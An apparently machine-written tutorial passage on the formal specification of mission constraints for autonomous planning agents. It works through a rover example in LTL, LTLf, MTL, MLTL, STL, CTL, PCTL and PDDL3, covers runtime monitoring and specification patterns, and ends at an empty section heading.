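# Formal specification of mission constraints for autonomous planning agents

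## Planning agents, mission goals and mission constraints

A planning agent is a system that receives goals and chooses its own sequence of actions to reach them. Planetary rovers, spacecraft, drones and underwater vehicles can work this way, and so can agents built on large language models (LLMs), whose actions are mostly calls to software tools. People who send such an agent on a mission usually care about more than the goal. They may want it to stay out of certain places, keep some fuel in reserve, or finish whatever it starts. A mission constraint is a condition like these that the whole course of the mission must satisfy, whatever plan the agent chooses. Formal specification means writing such constraints in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, so that a program can decide whether a plan or a run obeys them.

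The subject draws on two older fields, automated planning and formal methods. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces automated planning to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system should do and proving that it does so. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes their building blocks as models and specifications. Models represent what designers know about a system and its surroundings. Specifications state what designers require of the system and what they assume about everything outside its control.

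### Planning problems, plans and traces

A classical planning problem consists of a set of basic facts, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of facts true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. In the notation of Aiello and Georgievski, taking action a in state s leads to the state (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a), which is everything in s plus what the action adds, minus what it deletes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it.

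Consider a rover on a map with three places: a base B, a ridge R and a crater C. It starts at B with 100 units of battery and its arm stowed, and it cannot recharge. It has these actions, each of which also requires enough battery to pay for it:

| Action | Possible when | Battery cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drive between B and R, in either direction | at B or R | 15 |
| Drive between R and C, in either direction | at R or C | 15 |
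| Drive the shortcut from B to C, over sand | at B | 20 |
| Extend or stow the arm | anywhere | 0 |
| Take a sample | at C, arm out | 10 |
| Send data (everything collected so far) | at R | 10 |

The goal is a sample taken and then sent. The mission also has four rules:

- Never drive with the arm out.
- Never enter the sand.
- Never let the battery fall below 30.
- Send every sample taken.

A trace is the sequence of states or events that a plan or run produces. The rover's trace has to record both states and events, because the battery rule concerns states, while the driving rule concerns an action and the state in which the rover takes it.

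The example makes the usual simplifying assumptions of classical planning: the agent knows the initial state completely, each action has exactly one outcome, and nothing changes unless the agent acts. None of these holds on Mars, where wheels slip, dust settles on solar panels, and a drive expected to use 15 units may use 18.

### Why reaching the goal is not enough

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a widely used notation for planning problems. In PDDL the goal is a condition on the end of a valid plan, as *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) explains. It leaves open everything that happens before the end. The rover has at least two ways to reach its goal:

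| Step | Shortest plan | Battery after | Plan that keeps the rules | Battery after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive B to C over the sand | 80 | Drive B to R | 85 |
| 2 | Extend the arm | 80 | Drive R to C | 70 |
| 3 | Take a sample | 70 | Extend the arm | 70 |
| 4 | Drive C to R, arm still out | 55 | Take a sample | 60 |
| 5 | Send data | 45 | Stow the arm | 60 |
| 6 | | | Drive C to R | 45 |
| 7 | | | Send data | 35 |

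The shortest plan is valid, needs two fewer actions and leaves the rover with more battery, but it has the rover cross the sand and drive with its arm extended. A planner that minimises steps or energy and is given only the goal will choose this plan every time, even if its software has no faults.

The sand rule has a precedent in NASA's rover Opportunity, which got stuck in a sand ripple at Purgatory Dune in 2005. According to *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), the ground team needed 39 sols (Martian days) of analysis, planning and command sequencing to free it. The ten extra units of battery for the detour through R seem small by comparison, but the planner can't take that into account unless someone includes it in the problem.

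It is better to write the rules separately from the actions, even if software later folds them in. A designer could build some rules into the actions, for example by making "arm stowed" a precondition of driving, so that no plan could drive with the arm out. But a precondition describes what an action needs in order to work, and this rover can drive with its arm extended. Mixing what the rover can do with what it may do hides the rule from anyone who later wants to review or change it. The fourth rule also does not fit in a precondition, because it concerns what happens after the sample, and a precondition covers only the state before an action.

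The rules also interact. Suppose the rover has reached C by way of R and takes a second sample there. It has 50 units left and has broken no rule. But driving back to R leaves 35 units, and then sending leaves 25, which is below the floor of 30. If the rover doesn't send the samples, it breaks the fourth rule. Checking each action separately against the rules would allow the second sample, even though it makes breaking a rule later unavoidable.

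Goals and constraints usually come together. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes a common combination, the reach-avoid requirement, in which a vehicle must get from one position to another while avoiding every obstacle. For LLM agents, the rules are more often about order, such as requiring authentication before access to data. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, measures the combination with a "safe success rate", the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly with a plan that satisfies the stated property. An agent scores zero if it completes every task but always violates the property, or if it obeys every rule by doing nothing.

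### Safety and liveness

The four rules fail in different ways. A rover breaks the sand rule as soon as it drives onto the sand, and nothing it does later can repair this, but it has broken nothing yet while it carries an unsent sample, since it may still send it. Leslie Lamport described this difference in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, precisely defined both kinds of property. They treat a property as a set of infinite traces and extend a run that stops by repeating its last state forever.

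- P is a safety property if every trace that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. "Never enter the sand" is one.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that puts the whole trace in P. "Send every sample taken" is one.

The sending rule is what Alpern and Schneider call a "leads-to" property, meaning that any occurrence of one event is eventually followed by an occurrence of another. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Any mission constraint can therefore be split into a safety part, which a run violates at an identifiable point, and a liveness part, which a run violates only by never fulfilling it.

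The liveness definition considers every continuation that can be written down, even those the rover could never carry out. Suppose the rover reaches C with 70 units and takes five samples, which leaves it with 20. The drive to R would leave 5, and sending uses 10, so the samples will never reach Earth. The trace so far still does not violate the sending rule, because the definition allows a continuation that contains a "send". Showing that the rover can no longer send the samples requires a model of the rover as well as the trace. Lamport makes the same point about computer programs in *Session 9 Liveness*, where he says that someone watching an execution may be able to infer that the program will never terminate, but only if they know which program produced it.

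Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. Lamport notes that "the program eventually terminates" is a liveness property, but "it terminates within a billion years" is a safety property, because one can check it by inspecting a finite stretch of execution. Similarly, "send every sample within ten steps" would be a safety property. On an unattended mission, onboard software cannot detect a violation of a bare "eventually" until the mission is over, so a designer who wants an earlier warning has to specify a deadline.

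This technical sense of "safety" is also narrower than the everyday one. Sogokon and colleagues point out that industrial safety requirements often include things that must eventually happen. For example, an owner would not call a drone safe if it avoided every collision but never landed.

### Operating without supervision

In many missions, nobody can watch the agent's every step and stop it in time, so loosely worded rules may not be enough. *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers* (Masood, Gupta and Vasisht, 2026) puts the one-way signal delay between Earth and Mars at roughly 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are. An operator who sees a rover heading for sand is looking at a picture up to 22 minutes old, and the order to stop may take another 22 minutes to arrive. On 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours, according to JPL's *NASA’s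 Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). At that pace, a rover would travel about 70 metres during a 44-minute round-trip delay.

In practice the gap is longer still. The Mars rovers exchange most of their data through passing orbiters, about a dozen contacts a week, and the ground team typically uploads a new plan once per sol. Contact can stop when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars. *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4750-4762* (Thompson, 2025) describes how the Curiosity team prepared for such a period, from 27 December 2025 to 20 January 2026. They uploaded the plan for those weeks well ahead, parked the rover on a ridge they judged safe, and restricted use of its arm instruments days before the period began.

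Radio waves fade quickly under water, and acoustic links typically carry less than 10 kilobits per second with long delays, as *NemeSys* (2025) reports. This makes real-time supervision from shore impractical for long or remote missions, according to *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026), which stresses that the vehicle has to handle faults without an operator. The research vehicle Ran worked beneath Antarctic ice 200 to 500 metres thick, without continuous contact, on a route that its team had programmed in advance. On the last planned dive of an expedition in January 2024, it did not appear at the rendezvous point. The expedition's leader says in the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* that the team knows only that something unexpected happened under the ice.

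People can in principle supervise software agents, but the agents' speed makes this difficult. An LLM agent can issue tool calls faster than a person can read them, and many users stop approving each call because doing so slows the agent down. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study of its programming agent Claude Code found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that people grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

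One approach is to have people approve each complete plan before the agent starts, much as Mars teams have done for decades. This works as long as the terrain allows the agent to follow the plan. Once the agent replans by itself, nobody has seen the new plan, and only rules that cover every possible plan still apply. Space missions already use limited rules of this kind. *Space AI* (2025) describes onboard software that acts within "pre-authorised bounds" while the ground team is out of contact. One example is AEGIS, a system on Mars rovers that picks rocks for further measurement according to priorities that people set beforehand.

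Before contact ends, the people in charge must settle questions that an operator with a live link could answer as they arose. For the small rover, they must decide exactly what counts as sand and how the rover recognises it from its cameras. They must also decide which rule the rover should break if it cannot keep all four, and what it should do when it detects that it is about to break one.

### What each part depends on

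Keeping an agent within its constraints depends on the specification, its grounding, the mission model and the planner, which all depend on one another. The specification states the rules formally. Its value depends on whether its writers captured what they meant, and on the grounding, which is the rule that decides from sensor data or tool calls whether a basic statement such as "the arm is stowed" is true. The mission model describes the agent's actions, resources and surroundings. The planner searches this model for a plan that reaches the goal and satisfies the specification, so any error in the model or the specification carries over into the plan. The rover's rule-keeping plan ends with 35 units, five above the floor. If each of its three drives uses two units more than the model predicts, the rover finishes with 29 and breaks the rule, even though the plan was correct according to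 the model. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system".

A monitor is a program that observes a run as it happens and reports the status of each constraint. It can detect when the rover uses more energy than allowed, if the battery gauge is accurate. It can also test the assumptions behind earlier proofs, as Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) did in simulation in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*. They proved, among other things, that whenever their agent executes a move to a waypoint, it will eventually believe that it is there. Whether the rover is actually there depends on its navigation, which this proof does not cover. Another proof relied on assumptions about wind and radiation readings, and they added a monitor to check the readings against those assumptions during the run. They left the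 battery out of the model and assumed that its charge would be sufficient.

Unlike the monitor, which only reports, the enforcer blocks an action, replaces it or stops the agent. It needs the warning while a harmless action is still available, which for the rover with two samples means before the second sample. The planner also has to cope with the enforcer's interventions. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a driverless car with three simple and sensible components: a route planner, a safety system that braked hard when the car strayed from its path towards an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. On a sharp turn from a slow start, the car could not follow the planned path and headed for a concrete barrier, so the safety system braked. The lower speed tightened the steering limit, and the car could get stuck, stuttering in the middle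 of an intersection. Analysis traced the behaviour to an unfortunate choice of parameters for the shape of the planned paths and found no inherent flaw in the software design.

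## Choosing a language for the constraints

Someone has to choose a language for the rover's four rules before software can check them. Some languages cover only the order of events, while others add durations, measured quantities or probabilities. These additions usually make the rules harder to compute with, and some raise questions that no algorithm can answer in every case. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues advise choosing the system model most appropriate for the application, which need not be the most expressive, and the same advice suits languages.

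Most of these languages start from atomic propositions, which are basic statements, such as "the arm is stowed", that are true or false at each step of a trace. In the traces below, position 0 is the start of the mission. Every later position records the action the rover has just taken and the state it led to. The plan that keeps the rules gives this trace:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
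|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | none | drive | drive | extend | sample | stow | drive | send |
| Arm stowed | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Battery | 100 | 85 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 45 | 35 |

### Linear temporal logic

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal reasoning as a way to verify both sequential and parallel programs. Linear temporal logic (LTL) comes from that work. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the standard definition, in which a formula is true or false at each position i of an endless trace. With φ and ψ standing for any formulas:

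- An atomic proposition holds at i if it is true at that position.
- ¬φ (not) and φ ∧ ψ (and) have their ordinary meaning, and φ ∨ ψ (or) and φ → ψ (if φ then ψ) follow from them.
- X φ (next) holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ (until) holds at i if ψ holds at some position j, where j is i or later, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

F φ (eventually) is short for true U φ, and G φ (always) is short for ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. The rover's rules need only F and G:

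| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never drive with the arm out | G (drive → stowed) |
| Never enter the sand | G ¬sand |
| Never let the battery fall below 30 | G enough |
| Send every sample taken | G (sample → F send) |

Here "sand" is true at a position that records a drive over the shortcut, and "enough" is true when the battery holds at least 30 units. The rule-keeping plan satisfies all four formulas. The shortest plan breaks the sand rule at position 1 and the arm rule at position 4.

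These formulas depend on details of the rover. The arm rule can check "drive" and "stowed" at the same position only because driving doesn't move the arm. If it could, the rule would have to check "stowed" one position before "drive", as G (X drive → stowed) does. The sending rule lets one "send" cover several samples. This is right for a rover that sends everything collected so far, but the rule would be too weak for a rover that sent one sample at a time.

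Negations are easy to misplace. Tumova and colleagues use ¬G epoxy in an example where a robot should stay off an epoxy floor. By their own definitions, this formula requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at least once. The correct formula for the ban they describe is G ¬epoxy.

### Traces that end

LTL is interpreted over infinite traces, which suits a robot that patrols a building indefinitely, but the rover's plan ends after seven actions. LTLf uses the same symbols but interprets them over finite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) describes how much this changes the logic. In LTLf, X φ holds only if there is a next position, and whatever "until" or "eventually" requires must happen by the last position.

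The formula G F send means that at every position, a "send" is either happening or still to come. It is true of the rover's trace in LTLf because the last position is a "send". If the rover then stands idle forever, the trace becomes endless and has no "send" from position 8 on, so the formula is false under LTL.

On an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ keeps recurring. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace, G F φ and F G φ both mean only that φ holds at the last position. A designer who writes G F report to make a robot report regularly has required only a report at the end of the mission. The rover's sending rule is still useful in LTLf because every sample needs a "send" before the trace ends.

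The "next" operator, X, can also give unexpected results at the end of a trace. The formula G (send → X stowed) fails on the rover's trace even though the arm is stowed, because nothing follows the "send" at position 7. LTLf therefore has a second operator, weak next, which is always true at the last position. Anyone writing a rule about the next step has to choose between the two operators based on whether the rule should hold when there is no next step.

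A basic question about any set of rules is satisfiability, or whether some trace could obey them all. For LTL this problem is PSPACE-complete. It can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the formula's length, but all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. *Modal Fragments* (2026) reports that the problem is NP-complete, which is generally considered easier, for formulas that use only F and G, as the rover's do, or only X. Satisfiability for LTLf is also PSPACE-complete, but *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that it becomes NP-complete if the traces have bounded length.

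Adding LTLf constraints to a classical planning problem doesn't move it into a harder complexity class. Classical planning is already PSPACE-complete, and De Giacomo and Vardi show how to turn a whole planning problem into one LTLf formula that is satisfiable exactly when a plan exists. For instance, the formula can include G (X sample → at C), which requires the rover to be at C before it samples. Adding LTLf constraints just makes this formula longer.

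LTLf can't express some patterns, such as a condition that must hold at every second position while the positions in between are left free. De Giacomo and Vardi's LDLf can, because it combines LTLf with regular expressions, the notation programmers use for text patterns. In LDLf, [(true; true)*] check means that "check" holds at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on. Satisfiability stays PSPACE-complete. Smith and Vardi (2025), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, reach the same expressive power by replacing the regular expressions with small automata, finite machines that read a trace step by step.

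### Deadlines

LTL can express the order of events but not the time between them. It can count steps, so "send within two steps" is written send ∨ X (send ∨ X send). But one step may be a drive of several hours and the next a minute of stowing the arm. Recording the state once a second would make the steps equal in length, but a two-hour deadline would then need 7,200 nested X operators.

Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to each operator. *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words* (Ouaknine and Worrell) credits the logic to Koymans. If time is in minutes, G (sample → F[0,120] send) requires the rover to send every sample within two hours of collecting it. *Optimal Mission Planner with Timed Temporal Logic Constraints* (Zhou, Maity and Baras, 2015) uses MTL to plan routes for a simulated quadrotor that has to survey three areas. Its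 formula F G[0,2] A means that the vehicle eventually reaches area A and stays there for two time units.

Exact times make it hard, and sometimes impossible, to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. As Amara, Foughali and colleagues recall in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026), satisfiability of MTL is undecidable over infinite traces with real-valued times, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every formula. Ouaknine and Worrell proved that it is decidable over finite traces, but the worst-case running time is non-primitive recursive, so it grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

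Designers can restrict MTL to make satisfiability easier to check. With whole-number time, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so checking may need exponential memory, according to *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2010). The same is true with real-valued time for MITL, a version of MTL that bans intervals containing only a single instant, such as "exactly five minutes later". Software is still scarce, and *MightyPPL* (2026), which describes a tool for MITL with operators about the past, reports only one other that supports this combination.

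Familiar rules of logic can also fail when formulas contain deadlines. In LTL, if "φ until ψ" is false, then either ψ never holds, or φ and ψ are both false at some position before ψ first holds. Amara and colleagues applied this equivalence to MTL in an earlier paper, and they now correct it with a counterexample. Take the formula (a ∨ b) U[1,2] b and a trace with c at time 0 and b at time 1. The formula is false because neither a nor b holds at time 0. But b occurs between times 1 and 2, and the position where both sides fail is at time 0, outside that interval. Neither case applies, so the rewritten negation is false when it should be true.

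Mission-time LTL (MLTL) avoids undecidability by using only whole-number time and traces that end. Li, Vardi and Rozier (2022), in *Satisfiability checking for Mission-time LTL (MLTL)*, describe it as LTL with a bounded interval on each temporal operator. The designer chooses the time unit. A rule without its own bound applies for the whole known length of the mission, such as the half-hour battery life of a drone. For a 60-step mission, the rover's rule to send within ten steps of taking a sample could be G[0,60] (sample → F[0,10] send). *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026) calls the number of steps needed for a verdict on a bounded formula its horizon. The horizon here is 70, because the deadline for a sample taken at step 60 is step 70.

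"Until" has a different meaning in MLTL than in MTL. On the rover's trace, stowed U[5,7] send is true in MLTL, which requires the arm to be stowed only from the start of the interval, at positions 5 and 6. The same formula is false in MTL over whole numbers, which requires the arm to be stowed from position 0, because the arm is out at positions 3 and 4. Li and colleagues consider the MLTL version friendlier to people who write specifications, but anyone who moves a formula from one logic to the other has to rewrite it.

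Runs that end early also need care. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (Kosaian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines "always" as true and "eventually" as false over any interval that begins after the trace ends. On the rover's eight-position trace, G[20,30] enough is therefore true, even though the trace ends before position 20.

Satisfiability of MLTL is NEXPTIME-complete, so known algorithms can take more than exponential time in the worst case. The problem is hard because a short formula can specify a long interval. For example, Li and colleagues' translation into LTLf turns F[0,1000] send into about a thousand nested "next" operators. If every interval starts at 0, which they say is more common in practice, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like LTL satisfiability. In their experiments, a model checker (a program that searches a model for violations) did best when the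 intervals spanned fewer than 100 steps. For longer intervals, the general-purpose solver Z3 scaled better.

Aerospace teams use MLTL. Kosaian and colleagues report that the team developing the Vehicle System Manager for Gateway, NASA's planned lunar station, chose MLTL for that system's requirements after surveying verification tools and their languages. Japan's space agency, JAXA, used it for an autonomous satellite with limited resources. Engineers can write MLTL rules in structured English with the tool FRET and monitor them on board with R2U2. Kosaian and colleagues also say the model checker nuXmv accepts only part of the language, allowing bounds on "always" and "eventually" but not on "until".

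### Measured quantities and robustness

Writing the battery rule as `G enough` loses the battery level, since a run that never drops below 90 and one that touches 30 both satisfy it. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the numeric values. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced STL in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* by combining a bounded part of MITL with a mapping from signal values to true-or-false statements.

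An STL formula applies the operators of MTL to conditions of the form μ(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) is the state at time t and μ turns that state into a number. For the battery rule, μ is the charge minus 30. In a later paper, Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal x that must always stay between −6 and 6. Whenever a trigger rises, x must also come within 1 of zero in at most 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The second requirement is written G (rise → F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1)).

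Besides true or false, STL can give a number called robustness, ρ, which measures how far a run is from breaking a formula, or how badly it has broken it. Tumova and colleagues define it as follows:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| F[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| G[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
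| φ U[a,b] ψ | the maximum, for t″ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t″) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t to t″ |

On the rover's trace, the charge minus 30 is 70, 55, 40, 40, 30, 30, 15 and 5. The rule is an "always" formula, so its robustness is the minimum of these values, which is 5. The battery only drains, so the value doesn't drop below 5 between the recorded positions. The rule would still hold if every reading were up to 5 units lower. If each drive used two extra units, as in the earlier example, the robustness would be −1.

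A planner that maximised battery robustness alone would choose the shortest plan, which has a battery robustness of 15 but crosses the sand. Robustness also reflects only the worst moment of a run, so a brief dip to 31 scores the same as an hour at 31. If a run stays 5 battery units above the floor and 3 metres from the sand, the robustness of both rules together is the smaller number, 3, even though battery units and metres are not comparable. The designer has to put the quantities on a common scale first, and the choice of scale affects which plans look best.

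Tumova and colleagues note that verification and synthesis (automatically constructing plans or controllers that satisfy a formula) are generally undecidable for STL. Both are generally decidable for LTL. Computing the robustness of a single recorded run is much easier, and optimisation software can search for runs with high robustness.

### What must already have happened

Many rules for software agents take the form "do this only if that has happened", such as the rule that an agent must authenticate before it accesses data. Past-time operators express such rules directly. O φ (once) holds if φ holds now or held earlier, so the authentication rule becomes G (access → O authenticated). H φ (historically) holds if φ has held at every position so far. φ S ψ (since) holds if ψ held at some position up to now and φ has held at every position after it.

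"Since" is useful when later events can cancel an earlier permission. Suppose an LLM agent may transfer money only if the user has confirmed the payment and nobody has changed the recipient since then. The formula is G (transfer → (¬change S confirm)). "Since" also helps when a log contains events but no states. If the rover's log listed only its actions, the arm rule could be G (drive → ¬(¬stow S extend)), which means that once the rover extends the arm, it doesn't drive until it has stowed it.

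According to *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, 2020), formulas built entirely from past operators express exactly the same properties of finite traces as LTLf. Turning a past-only formula into an automaton can take exponentially less computation. However, translating between the two forms takes a lot of computation, so designers get this benefit only if they write the rule with past operators from the start.

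### Possible futures and probabilities

The logics so far describe one trace at a time. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that such logics can describe what happens in a run but not which other actions were possible. Branching-time logics can express possibilities, such as "the rover can still get its samples back to R", because they interpret formulas over the tree of the agent's possible futures. *The Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, by Ben-Ari, Manna and Pnueli, introduced separate operators for properties that hold along some path and those that hold along all paths. In the branching logic CTL, EF send means that some possible future contains a "send".

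The CTL formula EF send covers a case that LTL misses. When the rover has taken five samples at C and no longer has enough battery to send them, its trace has not yet violated G (sample → F send), but EF send is already false. Software can detect this using a model of the rover.

Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces "some path" and "all paths" with a probability. Suppose that each drive independently has a 10 percent chance of using 18 units instead of 15. One 18-unit drive leaves the rule-keeping plan at 32 units, and two leave it at 29, which breaks the battery rule. The probability of at least two such drives out of three is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so the plan keeps the rule with a probability of 97.2 percent. It satisfies P≥0.95 [G enough] but not P≥0.99 [G enough]. For physical robots, a probability is often the only guarantee that can be justified, but its value depends on the 10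 percent figure and on the assumption that the drives are independent. If loose ground made all three drives use 18 units together, the plan would fail 10 percent of the time.

### Constraints in a planning language

People who already use a PDDL planner may not need a separate logic. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, extended the planning language with trajectory constraints, which apply to the states a plan passes through. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) defines several of them exactly. For example, "always" requires a condition in every state, and "sometime" requires it in at least one. "Sometime-before φ ψ" requires that whenever φ holds in a state, ψ held in a strictly earlier one. The rover's rules could look like this:

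```
(:constraints (and
  (always (not (drove-arm-out)))
  (always (not (crossed-sand)))
  (always (>= (battery) 30))
  (sometime-after (unsent) (not (unsent)))))
```

PDDL3 constraints describe states and cannot mention actions, so the designer must add facts that record what the rover did, such as "crossed-sand", which the shortcut makes true. Sampling makes "unsent" true and sending makes it false. The operators in the competition version of PDDL3 also cannot be nested, so the language provides common combinations. One of them, "always-within", adds a deadline. With a limit of 10, it would require the rover to send within 10 time units of sampling.

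The choice of constraint affects how early a planner can reject an invalid plan. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) explains that a planner can drop a partial plan as soon as it breaks a "sometime-before" constraint. With a "sometime-after" constraint, the planner has to wait until the plan is complete, because a later action might still satisfy the constraint.

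PDDL3, the version of PDDL for the fifth International Planning Competition, also introduced soft goals and constraints. A valid plan may leave these unmet, at a penalty that the designer sets. This penalty differs from STL robustness, which measures how far a run is from breaking a rule. For the rover, "never enter the sand" should be a hard constraint, while "finish with at least 50 units" could be a soft one.

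### Comparing the languages

A mission can use more than one language. The rover's designers could plan with LTLf, treating "at least 30 units" as an atomic proposition, and have an onboard monitor evaluate the same rule in STL to track how much margin remains.

| Rules and runs | Language | What it opens | What it closes or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, untimed, endless, hard | LTL | Search on finite graphs, games against an environment, model checkers | No durations or margins |
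| Discrete, untimed, finite, hard | LTLf | Automata for finite traces, no harder in the worst case than classical planning | No durations; patterns such as "every second step" need LDLf |
| Discrete, about what has already happened, finite, hard | Past-time LTL | Exponentially cheaper automata | Designers must write the rule in past form from the start |
| Discrete, timed in whole units, finite, hard | MLTL | FRET for writing, R2U2 for onboard monitoring | Long intervals make formulas expensive; nuXmv accepts only part of the language |
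| Discrete events at real-valued times, finite or endless, hard | MTL or MITL | Exact deadlines and durations | MTL is undecidable over endless traces; few tools for MITL with past operators |
| Continuous, timed, graded | STL | Robustness, optimisation, monitoring of sensor signals | Verification and synthesis are generally undecidable |
| Discrete, about possible futures, hard | CTL | Checks that a way out still exists | Needs a model; a single trace is not enough |
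| Discrete, about probabilities | PCTL | Limits on the risk of breaking a rule | Needs a model with reliable probabilities |
| Discrete or numeric, optional deadlines, finite, hard or soft | PDDL3 | Planners that support PDDL3 constraints | No nesting; extra facts to record actions |

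## Turning rules in words into formulas and testing them

The rover's four rules were easy to formalise because they were already short and separate. Real rule books are longer and leave more to the reader's judgement. The Rules of the Air, which govern pilots in Britain, run to some 15,000 words, and Sogokon and colleagues consider formalising all of them impractical. They describe a project that checked an uncrewed aircraft against only three passages, including a ban on taxiing without permission. They add that nobody can yet formalise rules that depend on a pilot having a certain level of skill.

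The work from rule book to tested formulas can go in six steps:

1. Pick the rules that apply to the agent, and split any sentence that contains several requirements.
2. Decide what each vague word means for this mission.
3. List the atomic propositions and decide how the agent will ground them.
4. Write each formula, starting from a known pattern if one fits.
5. Translate the formula back into plain words, and ask the person responsible for the rule whether they meant that.
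6. Test the formula by itself, together with the other rules, and on example traces.

Step 2 can change what a rule requires. A German traffic rule says that an overtaking driver must not endanger anyone following in the left lane. According to Sogokon and colleagues, the researchers who formalised it had to supply their own exact meaning for "endangered". The rover's designers must likewise choose an exact meaning for "sand", and the formula G ¬sand does not show that they made this choice.

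### Reusing known patterns

Many missions need the same few kinds of rule, so designers can reuse formulas that others have checked. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, collected such formulas for mobile robots. They searched 306 papers, covering five years at four major robotics venues, and found 245 mission requirements that involved movement. They labelled each requirement with keywords, merged labels that described the same problem, and produced a catalogue of 22 patterns for moving, avoiding and reacting.

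They illustrate the need for patterns with a robot that has to visit a kitchen and then an office. An expert might write F (kitchen ∧ F office). But a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. The Ordered Visit pattern rules that out by adding an "until":

F (kitchen ∧ F office) ∧ (¬office U kitchen)

Strict Ordered Patrolling is for a robot that must alternate between places forever. For two places a and b, the pattern is:

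G F (a ∧ F b) ∧ (¬b U a) ∧ G (b → X (¬b U a)) ∧ G (a → X (¬a U b))

The first part makes the robot keep visiting a and later b, and the second stops it from starting with b. The last two parts forbid a return to either place before a visit to the other. They also forbid staying at either place for two steps in a row, because the ban on returning begins one step after the robot arrives. The small rover spends four positions at C while it arrives, extends its arm, samples and stows, so it would break this rule. Menghi and colleagues give a variation for such robots that replaces the a before the arrow with a ∧ X ¬a, so that the ban begins only when the robot leaves.

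To test the catalogue, two of the researchers independently matched patterns to 436 requirements written in ordinary language, nearly all from the robot development tool Spectra. They could express 370 of them. Of those, at least one researcher found the wording ambiguous in 102 cases. In another 156, both thought the wording was clear but chose different patterns. They agreed on the remaining 112. Different patterns don't always mean different readings, but these two knew the catalogue better than anyone and still often disagreed, so a designer should not assume a sentence is clear because it seems clear.

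The catalogue did better with existing formulas, covering 1,154 of 1,251. It has no past-time operators, which 155 of the Spectra formulas used, but the researchers rewrote 129 of those formulas using patterns about the future.

### Structured English

Another way to avoid ambiguity is to restrict the English. Menghi and colleagues built a tool, PsAlM, in which users combine patterns with "and" and "or" in a fixed grammar and receive LTL or CTL formulas. NASA's FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, takes sentences made of fixed fields. These fields say in which part of the mission a rule applies, under what condition, to which component, with what timing, and what the component must then do. The rover's rules would look roughly like this:

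| Structured English | Formula |
|---|---|
| Whenever drive the rover shall immediately satisfy stowed | G (drive → stowed) |
| The rover shall never satisfy sand | G ¬sand |
| The rover shall always satisfy enough | G enough |
| Whenever sample the rover shall eventually satisfy send | G (sample → F send) |

Each word in FRET has one exact meaning, but writers can still choose the wrong word. "Whenever" covers every step at which the condition is true, while "when" covers only the steps at which it becomes true. Suppose a designer wants to ban sampling while the battery is below 50 but writes "when" instead of "whenever". The rule then bans sampling only at the step where the charge first drops below 50, and the rover may sample at the next step.

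### Mistakes that people make

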